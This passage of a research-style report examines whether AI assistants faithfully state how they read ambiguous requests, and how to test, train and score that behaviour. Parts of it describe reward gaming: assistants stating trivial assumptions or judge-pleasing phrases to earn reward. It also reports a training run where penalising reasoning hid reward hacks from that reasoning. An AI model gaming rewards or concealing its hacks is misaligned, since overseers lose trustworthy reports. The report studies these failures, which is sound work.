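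The same objection applies to the sycophancy probes, which Singh and colleagues didn't examine. "I didn't mess that up, did I?" sounds like a request for reassurance, so any competent reader could predict a high score for it. Steering is better evidence because it changes what the model writes. But probes trained on GPT-4o's scores could also steer Llama, so successful steering doesn't show that Llama's own statements describe what is happening inside it.

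So a model may use information about the user's purpose without being able to report it reliably. Kirchhof and colleagues' test is also much harder than stating one interpretation, because the model must describe every answer it might give and how likely each is. An assistant can state its reading accurately without introspection if it writes "New York" and then lists colleges there. It needs to know more about itself to say how likely it was to choose Minnesota, or which of 20 assumptions most affected a report. For those questions, repeated answers are better evidence than the model's own account.

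### Comparing the statement with the answer

The simplest check of a stated interpretation needs only one reply:

1. Remove the statement from the reply.
2. List the plausible readings of the request.
3. Ask a person or a second model how well the rest of the reply fits each reading.
4. See whether the stated reading fits best.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a prompt that could be used for the third step. It has a model score, from 0 to 10, how well an answer addresses an ambiguous question under one interpretation. But the score also depends on factual accuracy, so an answer that follows the stated reading could score low because it gets a fact wrong.

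Short answers are harder to check. When asked who has the most strikeouts, OLMo 2 13B specified the all-time Major League Baseball record by a pitcher. When told to reply in one sentence, it specified only "the MLB record". In four of the five examples that Baan and colleagues print, the one-sentence answer left out details that showed how the model had read the question. Database queries are also hard to check, because many users can't read them. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) recommends giving an interpretation with each query for this reason, but users still have to understand the query to check that the interpretation matches it.

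To catch an incomplete statement, the checker also has to find the assumptions the assistant didn't mention. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) presents a tool that does this for computer code. Wu counts something as an implicit assumption if the request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and a different choice would also satisfy the request but make the code behave differently. In one example, a user asks for a login system, and the code does two things the user didn't ask for. It scrambles passwords with MD5, a method too weak for the purpose, and it logs users out when the program restarts.

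The tool has a model list such choices, then links each to the lines of code it affects. GPT-4o wrote reference lists for 180 programming tasks, with an average of 3.8 assumptions each, and two developers who checked the lists for 30 of the tasks found almost all the assumptions valid. The best combination of open models scored 0.66 out of 1 against these lists, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong assumptions. A checker that relies on a model's list will therefore miss some of what the assistant left out.

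Comparing the statement with the answer can't detect a statement written after the fact, because such a statement fits the answer. The check also fails if the second model makes the same mistake as the first, for example by placing Rochester Community and Technical College in New York.

### Changing the stated reading

A developer can test whether a statement influences the answer by editing it:

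1. Keep the request the same, but change "New York" to "Minnesota" in the assistant's opening statement.
2. Have the model continue the reply from there, several times.
3. Do the same with the original statement, to see how much the answers vary by chance.
4. Compare the two sets of answers.

If the model still lists colleges in New York after the change, its statement probably had little influence on the answer. If the model reasoned before replying, the developer has to remove or edit that reasoning too, or the model may still favour New York.

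The developer shouldn't instruct the model too forcefully to follow the new reading. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) uses a prompt that tells a model to answer strictly under a given assumption and not fall back on the most famous answer. This is useful for finding out what the model would answer under each reading, but a model that follows such an instruction might still ignore a reading it stated itself.

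Wu's coding tool lets a developer change one assumption, for example by replacing MD5 with a stronger method, and have a model rewrite only the affected lines. The tool identified the right lines for 57 per cent of the assumptions the developers had checked, or 64 per cent with help from a stronger model. If a change seems to have no effect, the tool may therefore have rewritten the wrong lines.

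An answer may also stay the same because the model doesn't know the alternative answer. When Baan and colleagues replaced ambiguous questions with precise ones, Gemini's accuracy rose from 59.1 to 68.7 per cent, but Qwen3 8B's rose only from 33.1 to 33.7. A model that knows of no colleges in Rochester, Minnesota, might list the ones in Rochester, New York, whichever reading it had just stated.

### Answering without the statement

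The last check shows which reading the model follows when it doesn't state one:

1. Give the model the same request in 20 new chats and tell it to answer without saying how it read the request.
2. Sort the answers by the reading they follow.
3. Compare the most common reading with the stated one.

If 18 of the 20 lists are for New York, a statement that names New York matches what the model usually does. If 18 are for Minnesota, the statement may be false, or writing it may have changed the answer. If it changed the answer, the statement is faithful to the reply the user received.

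Comparing a model's repeated answers can miss an assumption that the model makes every time. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave three models short programming tasks that were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. For 50 to 73 per cent of these tasks, depending on the model and the type of task, all ten of a model's programs behaved the same way in tests, and often they were all wrong. In one task, the user wanted the largest whole number in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind. Belief-augmented generation has the same weakness, because a model's own answers can't reveal a reading that none of them follows.

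Sampling more answers can reveal more of the readings a model follows, but the cost soon adds up. If a model follows a certain reading one time in ten, there is about a 35 per cent chance that none of ten answers will follow it (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A developer needs about 300 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a reading that the model follows one time in a hundred. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for 378 short tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

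The results of this check are more informative when combined with those from changing the statement. Suppose the original statement named New York:

| Does the list change when the statement does? | Usual reading without a statement | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | New York | The statement can influence the answer, but the model would probably have chosen New York anyway |
| Yes | Minnesota | Writing the statement changed the answer |
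| No | New York | The model composed the statement to fit a reading it would have followed anyway, or doesn't know the colleges in Minnesota |
| No | Minnesota | The statement is false, and comparing it with the list should confirm this |

Running this for every reply would be far too expensive, but a developer could do it for a few hundred requests before releasing a model. This would be especially worthwhile if the developer had rewarded the model for stating its interpretation, because the model could have earned the reward with statements that only sounded right.

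## How the behaviour can be trained and scored

AI companies train assistants partly on people's preferences. Typically, a rater reads a request and two replies and picks the better one, and the company trains the model to write replies like the preferred ones. Replies that state an interpretation are likely to do badly in such comparisons. Suppose one reply is a list of colleges in Rochester, New York, and the other is the same list below the sentence "I'm assuming you mean Rochester, New York". A rater who also thought of New York learns nothing from the sentence. It helps only if the user meant Rochester, Minnesota, and writes back to say so, which the rater never sees. In the earlier comparison, this rater would count the three seconds spent reading the sentence but not the time saved by corrections.

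*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this kind of training gives chatbots bad habits. Raters who judge single replies may prefer a wrong or wordy answer to a clarifying question, because the question leaves the request unanswered. Their preferences may also differ from those of users. For example, raters may like long replies that cover every possibility, which users then have to read. The researchers didn't test this explanation by training a model in different ways, and Shaikh and colleagues' comparison of two Mistral models gives it only mixed support.

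Herlihy and colleagues had a model classify 600 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chats. More than 23 per cent were hard to answer well because they left out information. One example is "Suggest me places near 72nd St where I can park my car." GPT-4 usually answered even the incomplete requests directly.

In another test, GPT-4 recommended films to a simulated user who had revealed only some of his requirements. When it asked up to three questions first, its recommendations met more of the requirements, especially when the request had revealed one or none. The simulated user always answered these questions, though real users may not. But GPT-4's direct replies to the vaguest requests were its longest, so asking a short question first could save users some reading.

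Herlihy and colleagues improved the recommendations without retraining GPT-4. In one method, they told it to ask about important factors only if the user hadn't specified them. In another, they found the five most similar past requests, saw which type of reply had led to the best recommendations, and told GPT-4 to use that type. The types included direct answers, hedged answers and questions, but not answers with a stated interpretation. Both methods helped most with vague requests and changed little when the request was complete.

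### Scoring a reply by how the conversation turns out

Su and Cardie's *Knowing but Not Showing* calls for training that rewards models both for answering accurately and for acknowledging when a request is underspecified. A developer could reward these acknowledgements directly, or reward any response that leads to a good result later in the conversation.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* describes several earlier methods of the second kind. In one, simulated users mean different things by the same question, and the model learns to prefer the clarifying question that best recovers what each user meant. In another, the reward for a simulated conversation combines task success, efficiency and engagement.

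In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata came closer to training a model to say how it reads a request. They trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, to list up to five readings and answer each one. If a user asks for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers, so the model should write two database queries.

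When a request was ambiguous, the reward was the share of valid answers that the model found. When it was clear, the reward was the share of the model's answers that were right. A model earned half the full reward if it found one of two valid answers to an ambiguous request, or if it added a wrong second answer to a clear one. The researchers needed only the valid answers to compute the reward, so nobody had to write out the readings. The trained models found more of the valid answers than the comparison methods did, and human judges confirmed that the readings explained the answers.

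This teaches a model to show every reading instead of choosing and stating one. It also doesn't discourage needless statements, because the model is supposed to give one reading even when the request is clear, usually by restating the question. That does little harm in a database tool, but in a chat it would be over-disclosure, which means stating an interpretation when the request had only one sensible reading.

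### Training a model to ask better questions

The limited-interaction method, which researchers at MIT, BITS Pilani and Dartmouth College published in October 2026, trains models to ask questions when users may not want to answer many. The researchers define the value of a question as the improvement it can be expected to bring:

V(a) = E[max E(U(y) | a, o)] − max E(U(y))

Here a is the question, o is the user's answer, y is the assistant's output, and U(y) is how useful that output is to the user. Each maximum is over all the outputs the assistant could produce. The first term is the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, and the second is the best it can expect without asking. If someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue, a question about the table is probably worth more than one about the food.

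Training works as follows:

1. A model breaks a detailed description of a photograph into separate details, each with a check such as "Is the car red?"
2. The researchers hide between 1 and 15 details, and a model turns the rest into a natural request.
3. The assistant questions a simulated user, who has the full description but reveals only what the assistant asks about.
4. The assistant writes a description for an image generator, and a judge checks how many of the hidden details it contains. Their share is the reward.

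The assistant was Qwen3-8B, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite filled the other roles. The assistant tried each request 32 times, and the training reinforced attempts that did better than the average for that request. Most attempts included the details that were easy to guess, so an attempt did better than average mainly by asking good questions.

The researchers trained one version with patient users, who answered every question, and another with impatient users, who could stop at any point. The chance that an impatient user would answer at most b of B questions was (b/B)^1.5, so these users became more likely to stop as the conversation went on. The main baseline was the same model without this training. The table shows the share of hidden details recovered on 78 new requests. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the gains the researchers report.

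| Test | Untrained | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| One question per hidden detail, patient user | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| One question per hidden detail, impatient user | about 28% | 69.1% | 65.9% |
| Assistant decides when to stop, impatient user | about 13% | 61.9% | 57.7% |

Training made little difference when the assistant couldn't ask anything, so its gains came from better questions rather than better guesses. When the trained versions could choose when to stop asking, they tended to stop too early. Practising with impatient users gave no clear advantage, even in tests with impatient users.

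The researchers then tried the version trained with patient users on 76 people. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. These are the averages per round:

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
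| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got closer matches in less time and with fewer questions. The gains in similarity were small on a scale where a perfect match scores 1, and the researchers didn't measure whether people were happier with the images. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, whereas someone who asks for a good laptop may not know exactly what he wants.

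After adjusting for other differences, the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer. The reward didn't penalise length, so training didn't discourage long questions. A length penalty would matter even more for stated interpretations, because their main drawback for most users is the extra reading time.

### Rewarding a stated interpretation

None of these methods rewards an assistant for stating one reading and answering on it, but a developer could adapt them:

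1. Take a request with several readings and choose one at random as the user's hidden intent, in proportion to how often people mean it.
2. Let the assistant answer silently, state its reading and answer, or ask a question.
3. If the answer follows the wrong reading, let the simulated user notice with a realistic probability, which depends on what the reply disclosed.
4. If he notices, have him correct the assistant and let it answer again.
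5. Reward the final outcome and subtract a charge for the user's time.

With the costs from the earlier comparison, the reward would be:

R = −(t + rC + LM)

Here t is the time the user spends reading a statement or answering a question. C is 1 if the user has to correct a misreading and 0 otherwise, and M is 1 if the conversation ends with an uncaught misreading and 0 otherwise. As before, r and L are the time lost in those two cases. If an uncaught misreading wastes 200 seconds, stating the reading scores 0.6 higher on average than answering without stating it.

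That difference is tiny compared with the variation between conversations, since the user loses nothing if the guess is right and 200 seconds if he misses a mistake. With these numbers, a developer would need about 50,000 simulated conversations of each kind for the difference to be twice its standard error. It would be better to calculate the average directly, by scoring each reply against every possible intent and weighting the scores by how likely each intent and each correction is.

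The results would also depend on how carefully the simulated user reads. With the catch rates from the original comparison, it is worthwhile for the assistant to state its reading when the chance of a misreading exceeds about 8.3 per cent. If the simulated user catches every misreading that the assistant states, the threshold falls to about 2.4 per cent, and the assistant will learn to state its reading far too often.

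A simulated user who catches every misreading, whether or not the assistant says how it read the request, causes the opposite problem. The assistant gains nothing by stating its reading, so it will learn not to. Dutta and colleagues used a simulated user like this. Developers therefore need realistic rates for how often the user catches a misreading, both with and without a statement. These rates should vary by request, since some misreadings are easier to notice than others.

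An experiment with planted misreadings, like the one proposed earlier, could measure the catch rates. Developers would still have to test the trained assistant with real people. In the limited-interaction study, people answered fewer questions from the trained assistant than from the untrained one. The simulation of impatience was not designed to capture this difference. The researchers suggest that people may stop answering once they feel they have communicated enough.

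### Statements that earn a reward without helping

If a developer rewards the assistant whenever a judge finds a stated interpretation, the assistant may learn to begin every answer with one. The penalty for reading time discourages this if the training includes plenty of clear requests, because stating an interpretation of a clear request can only lower the reward.

If the reward depends on whether the stated assumption is correct, an assistant may also learn to state assumptions that are almost never wrong, such as "I'm assuming you want colleges that are currently open." It can then earn the reward almost every time without saying which Rochester it chose. If the reward depends on the outcome instead, a trivial assumption doesn't help, because it adds reading time without preventing any misreadings.

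The score has to depend on whether the outcome matches the simulated user's hidden intent, not on whether the user seems satisfied. Otherwise, a conversation counts as a success when a student happily accepts a list for the wrong state. Ratings from real users have the same weakness, because users didn't complain about most of the failures that Potts and Sudhof found.

### When a penalty removes only the words

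A length penalty can also do harm if nothing else in the reward offsets it, because the quickest way for an assistant to shorten its replies may be to stop stating its assumptions while still making them.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a similar case in a small training run at Google that was not part of any production model. A penalty for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

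The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, terms associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

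In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

The parallel with stated interpretations is loose, because Google's penalty affected a model's reasoning and not its replies to users. But if a company penalises phrases such as "I'm assuming" because users dislike preambles, the assistant may drop them and keep guessing New York. It would be safer to penalise every word equally, so that the assistant could save words elsewhere, and to penalise uncaught misreadings in the same reward.

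### A test with matched requests

A test should show whether an assistant states its reading when this is useful and leaves it out when it isn't. Developers could write requests in matched sets of three:

| Version | Example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | "What are some popular colleges in Rochester?" | Make clear which Rochester it chose, or ask |
| Clarified | "What are some popular colleges in Rochester, Minnesota?" | Answer without an added statement |
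| Clear | "What are some popular colleges in Albuquerque?" | Answer without an added statement |

The clarified version shows whether the assistant is reacting to the ambiguity or just to the word "Rochester". It also shows whether the assistant knows any colleges in Minnesota. If the assistant doesn't, a bad answer to the ambiguous version may not be due to a misreading.

Three rates would summarise the results. The needed-disclosure rate is the share of answers to ambiguous requests that name the reading that matters. The over-disclosure rate is the share of answers to clear or clarified requests that needlessly state a reading. The correct-final-reading rate is the share of conversations about ambiguous requests that end with an answer to what the user meant, after the user has had a chance to correct the assistant.

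All three are necessary, as some hypothetical assistants show. Each assistant guesses right on 70 per cent of the ambiguous requests. Users catch 50 per cent of misreadings when the assistant usefully states how it read the request, and 30 per cent when it doesn't.

| Assistant | Needed disclosure | Over-disclosure | Correct final reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never states its reading | 0% | 0% | 79% |
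| Always states its reading | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Always states a trivial assumption | 0% | 100% | 79% |
| States its reading mainly when needed | 80% | 5% | 84% |

The last assistant is almost as accurate as the one that always states its reading, and it rarely wastes anyone's time.

Even a low rate of over-disclosure can produce many needless statements if most requests are clear. Suppose 100 requests in 1,000 are ambiguous. The last assistant would make 80 useful statements and 45 needless ones. If its over-disclosure rate were 20 per cent, it would make 180 needless statements.

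When an assistant asks a clarifying question or answers every reading of the request, the test should count that response separately, since the assistant has not guessed silently. The test should also check that the answer follows the stated reading.

### Scoring against published rules

Developers who publish rules for their models can test how well the models follow them. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested this using rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 wrote test requests for each rule, and the researchers kept 20 per rule, 2,360 in all. They gave these to 16 models from six developers and had other models judge whether each reply followed the rule.

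The main measure was whether a company's models followed the company's own rules, as judged by its own models. Anthropic scored 0.816 out of 1, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. These figures don't show how often the models break rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose requests that would produce a mixture of good and bad replies. The models are also old by late-2026 standards.

A high overall score wouldn't show that a model follows OpenAI's advice to state assumptions, because a model can do well overall but badly on a particular rule. Anthropic's models, for example, followed OpenAI's rules better overall than OpenAI's own models did, but did badly on one that calls for short refusals without commentary.

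Judges can also take a rule too literally. One of OpenAI's rules required models to help prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice and admit their lack of expertise. The judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could save someone's life. A judge applying a rule about stating assumptions might demand a statement even when the request is clear. This error would show up on the clarified and clear versions in a matched set.

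If a company uses its own model as the judge, the judge is likely to misread requests in the same ways the assistant does. Giving the judge a list of the possible readings would help.

### Why judges can agree 96 per cent of the time and still be unreliable

Potts and Sudhof used two models to tag whether the assistant in a conversation had stated its interpretation. Their tags matched in 96 per cent of cases, but their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.22. Agreement can be high while kappa is low because stated interpretations are rare, so two models that nearly always answer "no" will nearly always match.

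The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. These made-up counts for 1,000 conversations give about the same results:

| | Second judge: stated | Second judge: not stated |
|---|---|---|
| First judge: stated | 6 | 19 |
| First judge: not stated | 20 | 955 |

The judges agree on 961 conversations, or 96.1 per cent. But the first finds a stated interpretation in 2.5 per cent of conversations and the second in 2.6 per cent, so they would agree on about 95.0 per cent by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.961 − 0.950) / (1 − 0.950), or about 0.22. At least one judge finds a stated interpretation in 45 conversations, but both find one in only 6. A program that always answered "not stated" would agree with the second judge 97.4 per cent of the time.

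Rarity explains the high agreement but doesn't fully explain the low kappa. The same two models agreed 98 per cent of the time on whether the assistant had asked a clarifying question, with a kappa of 0.70. If they used that tag about equally often, they applied it to only 3 or 4 per cent of conversations. Clarifying questions are probably easier to recognise than stated interpretations. One judge may count the heading "Popular colleges in Rochester, New York" as a stated interpretation, while another may look for a phrase such as "I'm assuming".

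Using such a judge to reward the assistant would be risky, because the assistant could learn to use whatever phrases the judge recognises. Scores should be more reliable if the judge answers a narrower question, such as whether the reply names New York, Minnesota, both or neither. Matched sets would also include many more stated interpretations than ordinary chats do, so the developer could check how often judges agree with people about the replies that contain one.
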